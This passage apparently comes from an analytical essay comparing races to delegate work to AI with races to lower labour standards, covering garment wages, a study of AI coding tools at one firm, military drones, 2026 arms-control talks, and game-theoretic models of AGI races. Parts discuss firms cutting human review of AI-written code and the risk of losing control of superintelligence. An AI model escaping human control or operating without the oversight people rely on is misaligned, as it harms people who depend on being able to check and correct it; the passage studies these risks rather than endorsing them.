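Heintz also estimated that, in 49 countries between 1981 and 1996, a 10 per cent rise in real wages went with 6.1 per cent fewer clothing jobs. Total pay would still rise by about 3 per cent, though the people who lost their jobs would get none of it. The estimate holds output constant, so it includes jobs lost when factories make the same number of garments with fewer people. It leaves out jobs lost when orders move abroad, which is the loss that governments fear in a race.

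Wages are also only one kind of labour standard. Heintz cites a 1996 study by the economist Dani Rodrik that found a correlation between better standards in general and higher labour costs. However, some standards have no fixed cost. Singh (2003), in *International Labor Standards*, reproduces the list of core standards that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up in 1996. The list prohibits forced labour, discrimination and the exploitation of children, and protects the rights to organise and bargain collectively, but it doesn't set a wage.

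The right to bargain costs an employer whatever its workers win by using it, and a ban on discrimination may cost nothing, so we cannot use the T-shirt figures to calculate what a country would save by denying people these rights. This may partly explain why the studies Hyde reviewed found no gain in foreign investment from low standards.

### What AI added at one software company

Software development provides some of the most detailed evidence of what firms have gained from AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues normally check before it is merged into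 the product.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because some of this increase might have happened without AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected all developers in the same month. On their preferred estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used the tools, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use.

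The true effect could be much smaller. Two other methods, which compare people who had adopted AI with only those who hadn't yet adopted it, give increases of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods count some of AI's effect as part of a general trend at the company. But developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, so none of the methods can fully separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who liked it.

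He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. They did not measure whether the additional code was worth anything to the company or its customers.

They regard their results as an upper bound, because the company placed no limit on spending on AI tools and encouraged people to experiment. Even at this company, the gain was 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, too little to distinguish from zero. Among the earlier studies they review, controlled experiments found that developers completed isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, but a field study found that it slowed experienced open-source developers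 down by 19 per cent.

The company also gave up some human checking. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. To keep human comments at 39 per cent, each reviewer would have had to comment on about twice as many pull requests as before.

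This is a small example of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to face if they insist on strict human oversight. A competitor that kept its old standard of review would have had to hire more reviewers or accept fewer changes. The company's customers may not have been any worse off. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures would miss service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain.

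### The savings compared

To compare these gains with the T-shirt, suppose a developer costs $12,000 a month. In April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, up from $42 in July 2025. The April spending adds about 7 per cent to the cost of a developer. If output is 1.46 times as high, the cost of each pull request falls by 27 per cent. If developers account for 30 per cent of a software company's costs, and the company wants only as much code as before, its total costs fall by 8 per cent. With the lower estimate of a 14 per cent increase in output, they fall by about 2 per cent.

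| Case | Difference as a share of unit cost |
|---|---|
| AI replaces half of a wholesaler's buyers at a 70 per cent saving | 0.35% |
| Wages fall by a tenth, Bangladeshi T-shirt | 1.2% |
| Mexican garment wages fall as they did in 2001–2011 | 3% |
| Chinese instead of Mexican wages, 1997 shirt | 9% |
| Minimum wage instead of a living wage, Bangladeshi T-shirt | 17–40% |
| Developers use AI tools, software company | 2–8% |

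On these figures, AI may already save a software company more than a garment exporter gains by trimming an existing protection, though it saves less than Bangladesh does by not requiring a living wage. The wholesaler's saving on salaries is the smallest of these, so its case for delegation depends on whether the software makes better purchasing decisions than people do. A study of programmers is weak evidence about that.

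The range for software leaves out the cost of the company's other AI tools and of the additional review, and it assumes that an extra pull request is worth as much as an earlier one. With the 1.46 estimate, the spending on Claude Code pays for itself if the extra pull requests are worth, on average, at least 16 per cent as much as the earlier ones. That threshold is low, but nobody has shown that the company met it.

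The company doesn't seem to have used AI to employ fewer developers. Its total output grew by more than its output per person, which implies that the number of people submitting code rose by about half. It used the gain to produce more software, which is valuable only if customers pay for it or would have left without it. Much of that value could disappear if competitors also double the number of features they offer.

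### Acting on expected gains

Firms have to decide whether to delegate before they know what they will gain, and proof might take a long time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target, and took ten months to nearly double. There were similar delays with the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which, according to research He and colleagues cite, raised productivity only when firms also reorganised their work and trained people in new skills.

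Many companies already require their employees to use AI. Shopify, an online-shopping software company, has told all its employees that it expects them to use AI effectively, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt the tools. He and colleagues write that such demands rest on the large payoffs industry leaders publicly promise, while credible evidence supports far smaller ones.

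These firms may still be acting sensibly. Suppose a firm's profit is 3 per cent of its costs, and preparing to delegate would add 1 per cent to those costs. It sees a one-in-five chance that delegation will cut its unit cost by 8 per cent. The expected saving is 1.6 per cent, so the investment is worthwhile even though it will probably fail.

Waiting could also be dangerous. If delegation works and rivals pass the whole saving on to customers, a firm that hasn't prepared has to cut its prices by the same amount and loses about 5 per cent on everything it sells. If delegation doesn't work, a firm that prepared loses only 1 per cent, though it would lose much more if preparing meant dismissing experienced staff. Fear of the 5 per cent loss could start a race even if most managers doubt that delegation will work.

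Beliefs about competition can also drive a labour-standard race when the gains are small. Robinson argues that Mexican employers can use the threat of Chinese competition to win concessions from their workers, even though low Chinese wages are not the main reason for Mexico's losses. Workers cannot easily judge how likely their factory is to close, so some accept less pay or give up some rights. He holds the employers and governments that make the threat responsible for the result.

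Expectations about AI have a further effect if the gains grow with use. Three months after developers in the software company adopted AI, they produced about 1.5 times as much as they would have without it, and after nine months about twice as much. A firm that starts early because it overestimates the immediate benefit could therefore gain experience that later increases the benefit, and its rivals would have reason to worry about starting late. He and colleagues caution that this pattern may have other causes, since more productive developers may have used the tools more and the AI models improved during the same months. If better models explain most of the gain, a late starter could buy the same improvement without the experience, and would lose much less by waiting.

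## Military stakes: where the comparison with labour standards is weakest

When Bangladesh wins a clothing order, India and Pakistan lose the income but can compete for the next order. A state that falls behind a military rival may lose territory or even its independence, and may get no second chance. S, the payoff for being the only side to show restraint, can therefore be far lower in a military race than in a commercial one.

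### States that arm because they are afraid

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how states that want only to keep what they have can end up in an arms race. In a security dilemma, much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also threaten German trade and colonies.

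Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that the worst result of exploitation is the loss of sovereignty. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was fairly relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it could still stop an aggressor after its intentions had become clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait that long.

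Players in an assurance game need more trust to cooperate when S is lower, though the game remains an assurance game. In the earlier example with T = 2, R = 3 and P = 1, lowering S from 0 to −20 raises the trust threshold from 50 to 95 per cent.

Concern about relative position can change the game itself. Suppose each state subtracts a fraction of its rival's payoff from its own, because the rival could use its gains to attack:

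| Weight on the rival's payoff | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Defecting is dominant, and restraint gains them nothing |

The assurance game becomes a prisoners' dilemma once the weight states give to their lead over each other exceeds a third. If they care only about that lead, an agreement is pointless, because mutual restraint and mutual defection both leave them level. A government may resent a trading rival's success, but it rarely has as much reason to fear it as it would a military rival's.

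Fear can also lead a ministry to overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It left out the case in which neither built. According to the memo, if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before, which implies that R > P. But the memo did not compare building alone with mutual restraint, so we can't tell from it whether the game was a prisoners' dilemma or an assurance game.

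### Working hours in the munitions factories

Labour protections have occasionally had military stakes too. When war broke out in 1914, the British government suspended its rules on working hours in factories that made war materials. Men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and some worked more than 100. The government also lifted a ban on night work by women, which Britain had accepted under an international convention. The Munitions of War Act of 1915 banned strikes in the industry and stopped workers from moving to another munitions employer without their old employer's permission.

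Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, re-analysed figures that investigators for the government's Health of Munition Workers Committee had collected during the war. His main data cover four groups, about 210 workers in all, at a large factory in the Midlands. Most munitions workers earned piece rates, so the factories kept good records of output.

Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and after about 63 hours total output fell, so workers produced about as much in 70 hours as in 56. For a given number of hours, working on Sunday reduced the week's output by about 10 per cent. Pencavel estimates that 48 hours over six days produced 1.4 per cent more than 70 hours over seven. On these figures, 70 hours would have produced only about a tenth more than 48 even without the loss from Sunday work.

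The longest hours therefore did not help Britain fight Germany, whatever hours German factories worked, so the game over limiting hours was close to harmony. In January 1916 the committee recommended that men work no more than 65 to 67 hours a week, and women and boys no more than 60. In its final report it called for even shorter hours, and it knew of no employer who wanted to return to long hours after trying shorter ones.

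The sample is small, and people may work differently in a national emergency. The figures also leave out workers who were off sick, so they may understate the damage from long hours. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel argued that a long week leaves workers too little time to recover, which harms their work the following week. If so, the useful limit on hours was lower than a single week's output suggests.

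But this limit applied to each worker's hours, and suspending other protections may have brought military gains. The committee found that people who alternated between weeks of day work and weeks of night work produced about as much per hour at night as during the day. A factory with plenty of workers but too few machines could therefore have nearly doubled its output by adding a night shift. The ban on night work by women would have made this difficult, since women had replaced many of the men who left to fight.

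A government loses little military strength by keeping labour protections in peacetime, because it can suspend them when a war begins, as Britain did. The protections matter mainly in long wars, which leave time to suspend them. Jervis points out that when attack is easier than defence and wars are short, the fighting may end before even a strong economy can supply its army. A country that adopts an eight-hour day in peacetime therefore doesn't leave itself open to invasion. Its S is lower than R mostly because it may lose trade.

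### Drones and the people who fly them

In the munitions factories, fatigue limited what an employer could gain from longer hours. Software doesn't get tired, so an army could gain far more by delegating to it. Armies' actual gains so far are harder to establish.

Dasdan treats the war between Russia and Ukraine as proof that competition overrides attempts to control weapons. He writes that both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, and that Ukraine was expected to produce 4.5 million in 2025. That is 375,000 a month, so the two figures must measure different things. Neither shows how much the armies have delegated to AI. Dasdan acknowledges that people still pilot most of the drones remotely. An army with a million of these may delegate less than one with a hundred drones that choose their own targets.

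Dasdan's evidence on autonomy is indirect. He argues that if governments could not restrain remotely piloted drones, which inspectors can see and count, they will do even worse at restraining autonomous ones, whose software inspectors would have to examine. But he names no agreement that limited remotely piloted drones before the war, so their spread doesn't show that an agreement failed. Two armies that are already fighting also have strong reasons to add weapons, whether they were in a prisoners' dilemma, an assurance game or deadlock beforehand. And by Dasdan's own account, autonomous drones make more mistakes when nobody oversees them, so an army could want many more drones and still want people to fly them.

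CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that armed drones have chosen and struck targets on their own in some conflicts, but that armies have not adopted them widely. The claim about limited adoption is more believable because the activists want strict rules on these weapons and have no obvious reason to play down their use. But it isn't a measurement, and it doesn't show whether the drones did better than human pilots.

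An army's gain from delegating to AI depends on what it is short of. An army that flew 4.5 million drones a year, or about 12,300 a day, would need about 1,500 pilots on duty if each could manage eight flights a day. With software that let one person supervise five flights at once, it would need about 300. That would be a large saving for an army short of pilots, but it wouldn't produce more strikes if the army were short of drones. Autonomy could also help against jamming, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot may be useless unless it can steer itself.

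The saving in pilots resembles the wholesaler's saving on buyers' salaries, so two governments that cared mostly about it could be in deadlock. The ability to hit more of the enemy's forces suggests a prisoners' dilemma instead, because if both armies acquire it, each also loses more of its own forces, and both could be worse off than before.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive

The case for delegating quickly is strongest if a lead in military AI could settle a conflict. Researchers have examined this possibility mainly in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models that race but says little about the gradual handover of military work to AI.

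In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. One of them builds AGI first and gets a payoff of *A*, while the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of accidents, misuse or war. Accelerating alone pays if

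(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If this is true, the race is a prisoners' dilemma. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the race is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the payoff order of an assurance game. The table shows examples with *A* = 100 and *x* = 0.3. The last column shows how confident a country must be that its rival will show restraint before it should do the same.

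| *B* | *c* | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 72 | 70 | 60 | 48 | Prisoners' dilemma | – |
| 40 | 20 | 62 | 70 | 50 | 38 | Assurance game | 60% |
| −40 | 20 | 38 | 30 | 10 | −18 | Prisoners' dilemma | – |
| −40 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 0 | −28 | Assurance game | 93% |
| 80 | 10 | 84 | 90 | 80 | 76 | Assurance game | 40% |

Abraham and colleagues assume that the country that comes second still benefits from AGI, so *B* is positive. The rows with *B* = −40 instead assume a decisive advantage, which would let the winner dominate the loser. With *c* at 20, this turns an assurance game into a prisoners' dilemma. But a decisive advantage may also increase the danger, for instance by provoking a rival to attack. This is part of the reason Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion. If the added danger raises *c* to 30, the race is an assurance game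 again, although each country would need to be 93 per cent sure that the other would cooperate. People who agree that the advantage would be decisive can therefore still disagree about which game the race is.

In the last row, the advantage is small. Each country has little to fear from coming second, so it needs much less trust. This is the most hopeful case for an agreement, as long as acceleration is still dangerous enough to be worth avoiding.

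There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. Dasdan notes that rivals may copy or steal AI systems or develop them independently. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which by his account matched leading reasoning systems in early 2025 with far more efficient training. The United States had a similar debate over the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Both countries had the bomb within a few years, and neither could use it to disarm the other.

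The RAND model cannot produce deadlock. In it, acceleration changes who is likely to be first and adds a danger, but AGI is worth the same whenever it arrives, so mutual acceleration only lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. If faster development also brought medical or economic benefits sooner, both countries might prefer racing over mutual restraint.

A second version of the model is more useful for thinking about delegation. In it, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. In most rounds nobody builds AGI, and each country gets a smaller return from the progress it has made. The less likely AGI is to arrive in any one round, the more these smaller returns matter. In the extreme case, where AGI has almost no chance of arriving, mutual restraint is stable only if it gives each country a higher return per round than accelerating alone would. Gradual delegation has no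 end point either, so a ministry deciding whether to remove an officer from a chain of command would face much the same question, and a decisive advantage at the end of the race would have little bearing on the answer.

### Why an army might keep its officers

Armies have their own reasons to keep people in control, one of which is that people catch mistakes. Suppose software selects 100 targets a day and gets 10 of them wrong. An officer who checks each target has time for only 60 and lets one mistake through. With the officer, the army hits 59 correct targets instead of 90 but makes nine fewer mistakes. The army does better with the officer if a mistake does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a correct strike does good. That seems plausible if the mistakes kill its own soldiers or bring another country into the war. If the army does better with the officer whatever the enemy does,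 the game is harmony, as it was for the longest hours in the munitions factories.

The army may judge the payoffs differently if it believes that the side that strikes first will win. Jervis describes this belief in Europe before 1914. Leaders expected a short war in which the first army to move could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and they knew that their rivals expected the same. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. The navies were under less pressure to strike first, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal defences would make it extremely difficult to attack a fleet in port. Ministries that overestimate what faster software can do could put themselves under the same pressure as the armies of 1914.

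Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes that distinction harder to draw. Software that sorts radar signals can help shoot down incoming missiles or choose targets for a first strike, and a rival may be unable to find out which it is used for.

If both sides delegate their responses to software, a false alarm could start a war before anyone had time to stop it. This might make mutual defection worse for each state than restraining alone (S > P), which would make the game chicken. Jervis explains that players of chicken try to convince each other that they will not back down. A ministry could do this by delegating to software that responds to an attack automatically and cannot be called off, since a rival must take that threat seriously. The danger of delegation might therefore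 be a reason to delegate in chicken, whereas in an assurance game it is a reason to hold back.

Handing decisions to AI can also weaken a government's control of its own policy. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 written scenarios based on games such as the prisoners' dilemma and chicken. In the prisoners' dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action that was better for both sides together 98 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In one of these scenarios, a defence minister had to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Claude recommended limits and Grok recommended acceleration. If a ministry followed such advice, switching software suppliers might change its arms policy.

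The scenarios are hypothetical, and companies have since released newer models. The scenarios also provide little evidence about which game real states are playing, because an AI model, GPT-5.1, matched real AI risks to games and wrote scenarios to fit. It matched risks involving several players to an average of three different games each, so the autonomous-weapons scenario is a prisoners' dilemma because GPT-5.1 wrote it as one.

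### What governments signed in 2026

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration. The signatories committed to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. They also agreed to share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", an exception that allows a state to withhold what a worried rival would most want to know.

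Neither the United States nor China signed the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements by late February, compared with more than 50 for the first summit's document in 2023 and more than 60 for the second's in 2024. A later list in the declaration, published by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 countries, including Britain, France, South Korea, Ukraine and Pakistan, but not India.

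A refusal to sign doesn't show which payoffs a government expects. Delegates told Waldersee (2026), who covered the summit for Reuters, that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* noted beforehand that the United States would not drive the discussions as it had at earlier summits. A signature is weak evidence too, since the declaration has no penalties and a state could sign it while delegating as fast as it liked. The declaration might still build trust in an assurance game, but it does little to reassure a government that fears the United States or China, because neither signed.

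The UN talks in Geneva in November 2026 were about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without direct human control. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks were held under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a proposal. The parties agreed to two more years of work. A group of government experts will develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

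This opposition is more revealing than the missing signatures in A Coruña. A state in a prisoners' dilemma or an assurance game should welcome a treaty that reliably binds its rivals. A state that opposes even negotiating one may be in deadlock, because it expects to do better if everyone is free to build these weapons. Or it may expect rivals to cheat, since inspectors would struggle to tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target. In that case it could still be in a prisoners' dilemma and doubt only that the treaty would work.

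Countries without advanced weapons industries have less to give up, which may explain some of the support for a treaty. Yet Ukraine, which is at war and makes drones in enormous numbers, was also among the countries that supported or would have accepted binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A state in a prisoners' dilemma would behave this way, building weapons as fast as it could while asking for rules that also bound its enemy. But Ukraine also depends on allies who favour such rules, so its position may be partly diplomatic.

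The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons may be the easiest part to agree on, because an army already has reason not to use a weapon that might turn on its own soldiers. Hyde similarly advised the ILO to begin with practices that bring a country no advantage. Restrictions on autonomous weapons that work reliably would be much harder to negotiate, because an army would least like to face those without having its own.

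## How bad it is when everyone defects, and for whom

A bad stock order costs one wholesaler money, and an unreliable weapon mostly endangers the people near it. Some AI failures could harm every player, including those that cooperated. A lone defector would then risk the same harm as everyone else, which lowers T, the payoff for defecting alone, and may change which game the players are in.

### The catastrophe threshold

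Suppose two states are deciding whether to build superintelligence. Each gets 0 if neither builds it. If one builds it alone, it loses control of the system with probability *p*, and the resulting catastrophe costs each state *D*. Otherwise the builder gains *W*. Building alone is therefore worth

T = (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.

Since R is 0, building alone stops paying once *p* is higher than

*W*/(*W* + *D*).

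If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (*D* = *W*), the threshold is 50 per cent. It is 10 per cent if *D* = 9*W* and 1 per cent if *D* = 99*W*. Two leaders who both put the risk at 5 per cent can therefore be in different games. A leader who thinks the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good will build even if the rival holds back, while one who thinks it is 99 times as bad will hold back if the rival does.

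If both states build, suppose each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the loser of the race loses *L*. Then

P = (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2 − *pD* and S = −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*.

The payoff when both states build (P) is higher than the payoff for holding back alone (S) unless catastrophe is certain, because a state that holds back while its rival builds faces the same danger and gives up its chance of winning. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoners' dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it.

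The threshold doesn't depend on *L*, so a greater fear of losing cannot turn the assurance game back into a prisoners' dilemma. But it increases how much the states need to trust each other. If *D* = 9*W* and *p* is 15 per cent, a state should hold back if it is more than 63 per cent sure that its rival will too when *L* = *W*, and more than 81 per cent sure when *L* = 4*W*. If *p* is 11 per cent, just above the threshold, it has to be 90 per cent sure even when *L* = *W*.

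If losing carries no penalty, the game can also be a deadlock, in which both states prefer racing to mutual restraint. With *L* = 0 and *D* = 9*W*, this happens when the risk is below about 5 per cent. The states are in a prisoners' dilemma between 5 and 10 per cent, and in an assurance game above 10 per cent.

The result also depends on the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. Suppose instead that each system built has its own 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both states build, the total risk is 28 per cent, so a state that stays out lowers it by 13 points even if its rival builds. With *L* = *W* and *D* = 9*W*, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does once each system's risk exceeds 11 per cent. The race is an assurance game only between 10 and 11 per cent, and a harmony game above that.

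### Four outcomes for two states

Roussel and colleagues model a race to superintelligence in which one state may be ahead. They give a safe win a value of 1 and measure the harm of a catastrophe against it. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

In their formulas, even when both states observe what they call a moratorium, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. A state therefore loses much less by pausing than in the simpler calculation above. If two states are level and the winner takes everything, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent but creates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worse than pausing if the catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. In the simpler calculation, a 15 per cent risk deters a state only if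 the catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad.

Roussel and colleagues call the four possible outcomes safe harmony (both pause), preemption (both race), trust (each does what it expects the other to do) and subversion (the leader pauses while the trailing state races).

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

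| Cost of catastrophe | Level (50%) | Small lead (73%) | Larger lead (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |
| 4 | Trust | Trust | Safe harmony |
| 10 | Safe harmony | Safe harmony | Safe harmony |

When the cost is 2, two level states could agree to pause. They can't if one has a small lead, because the state behind will probably lose a careful contest and has more to gain from racing, and the leader then races to stay ahead. With a larger lead, the leader is safe enough to pause even though its rival races. The table suggests that a small gap can be worse than none, although Roussel and colleagues associate preemption with nearly level states.

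A pause is easier to reach when the winner's advantage is smaller. If the loser gets 30 per cent of the value of a safe win instead of nothing, two evenly matched states can settle on a pause once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 0.8, rather than 1.6. Each pauses whatever the other does once the harm exceeds 5.9, rather than 8.9.

Greater technological uncertainty also favours pausing, because it makes extra speed less likely to decide who wins. If uncertainty doubles and the winner still takes everything, the two figures are 0.8 and 2.2. Confidence that a faster programme would win can therefore be dangerous, whether or not it is justified.

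The 15 per cent risk is the paper's own estimate, based on surveys. The paper also cites typical forecasts of human extinction of around 5 per cent. In research covering more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as extinction or a permanent loss of control. Earlier surveys put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. An estimate of 15 per cent is reasonable given this range, but these forecasts are about advanced AI in general and don't compare racing with pausing. If the risk from racing were 5 per cent, and racing gave a correspondingly smaller boost, evenly matched states could settle on a pause only if the catastrophe cost were at least 2.9.

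### Firms that could lose their profits

States may care about their citizens' survival, but a firm might slow down just to protect its own profits. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms would do so without government intervention. This model is also about building more capable AI, not delegating work to it.

Each firm can set its speed anywhere from a complete stop to a full race, and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a full race. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Firms can avoid this risk by advancing only as fast as safety research does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

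Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent, and safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 per cent a year, and if both pace, by about 5 per cent. Assume that the annual risk of disaster is the same however far AI is ahead of safety research:

| Annual risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | What firms can settle into |
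|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5–10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

Below 5 per cent, the firms lose more from slower growth by pacing than they gain from lower risk. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in an assurance game. Above 10 per cent, a firm with a small lead does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. It loses 10 points of growth a year but avoids a larger risk until its rival catches up.

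Faster safety research lowers both limits, because a firm that paces gives up less growth. If the research advances at three-quarters of full speed, the limits fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent. Funding safety research could therefore help firms slow down as well as make their systems safer.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can see each other's progress only when a new system is released, a firm can race in private and build a lead before its rival responds. If the annual risk in the example is 5.5 per cent and the firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, pacing can survive a delay of about a year in the rival's response. At a risk of 7 per cent, it can survive a delay of nearly five years, because racing in private is then more dangerous for the firm doing it.

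Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so in their model human extinction is no worse than both firms going bankrupt. They point out that firms would be more willing to slow down if they also counted the harm to others. If they don't, the risk of a disaster could be high enough that society would want to prevent it, but too low to make the firms slow down.

### How people played a risky race

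The thresholds show what players should do if they calculate correctly and care only about the stated payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually play. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round.

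Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared the points if they were level. A winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version, for a company that always played Unsafe, and half that for one that played Unsafe half the time.

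Leaving out the prize and the setback, a single round is a deadlock, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. The whole race can be a different game. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always play Safe get 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who always play Unsafe get 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each without a setback, or 68(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the maximum risk. Once *p* exceeds about 13 per cent, both players do worse if they always play Unsafe than if they always play Safe.

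The same arithmetic gives all four payoffs if players choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85 | 59 | 48 | 5 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Assurance game |
| 95% (not tested) | 6 | 59 | 3 | 5 | Harmony |

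The race becomes an assurance game when the maximum risk reaches about 52 per cent, and a harmony game at about 92 per cent. At 90 per cent, a player choosing between Safe and Unsafe should play Safe even if the other player is only 3 per cent likely to do so. Yet participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the same as at 60 per cent, and 64 per cent of the time when it was 10 per cent. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, or that attitudes to risk would affect their choices.

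People could also mix the two choices, which makes the result less surprising. Someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead of an opponent who always plays Safe, with little chance of a setback. Always playing Safe is therefore easy to exploit, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

In analyses they had not planned, Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants tended to copy their opponents. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In the planned analysis, this link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

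The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, participants who were further behind seemed more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

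The setback also differed from a catastrophe because it affected only the winner. A player who stayed just behind could keep their earnings from each round while the winner took the risk. A state that let its rival build a dangerous superintelligence would have no such protection. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to competition than of how they respond to shared harm, and behaviour in a contest for £2 is weak evidence of how governments would behave.

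### The same race played by language models

A firm or ministry might also ask an AI system to make such choices. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race and compared their first five rounds with the human data:

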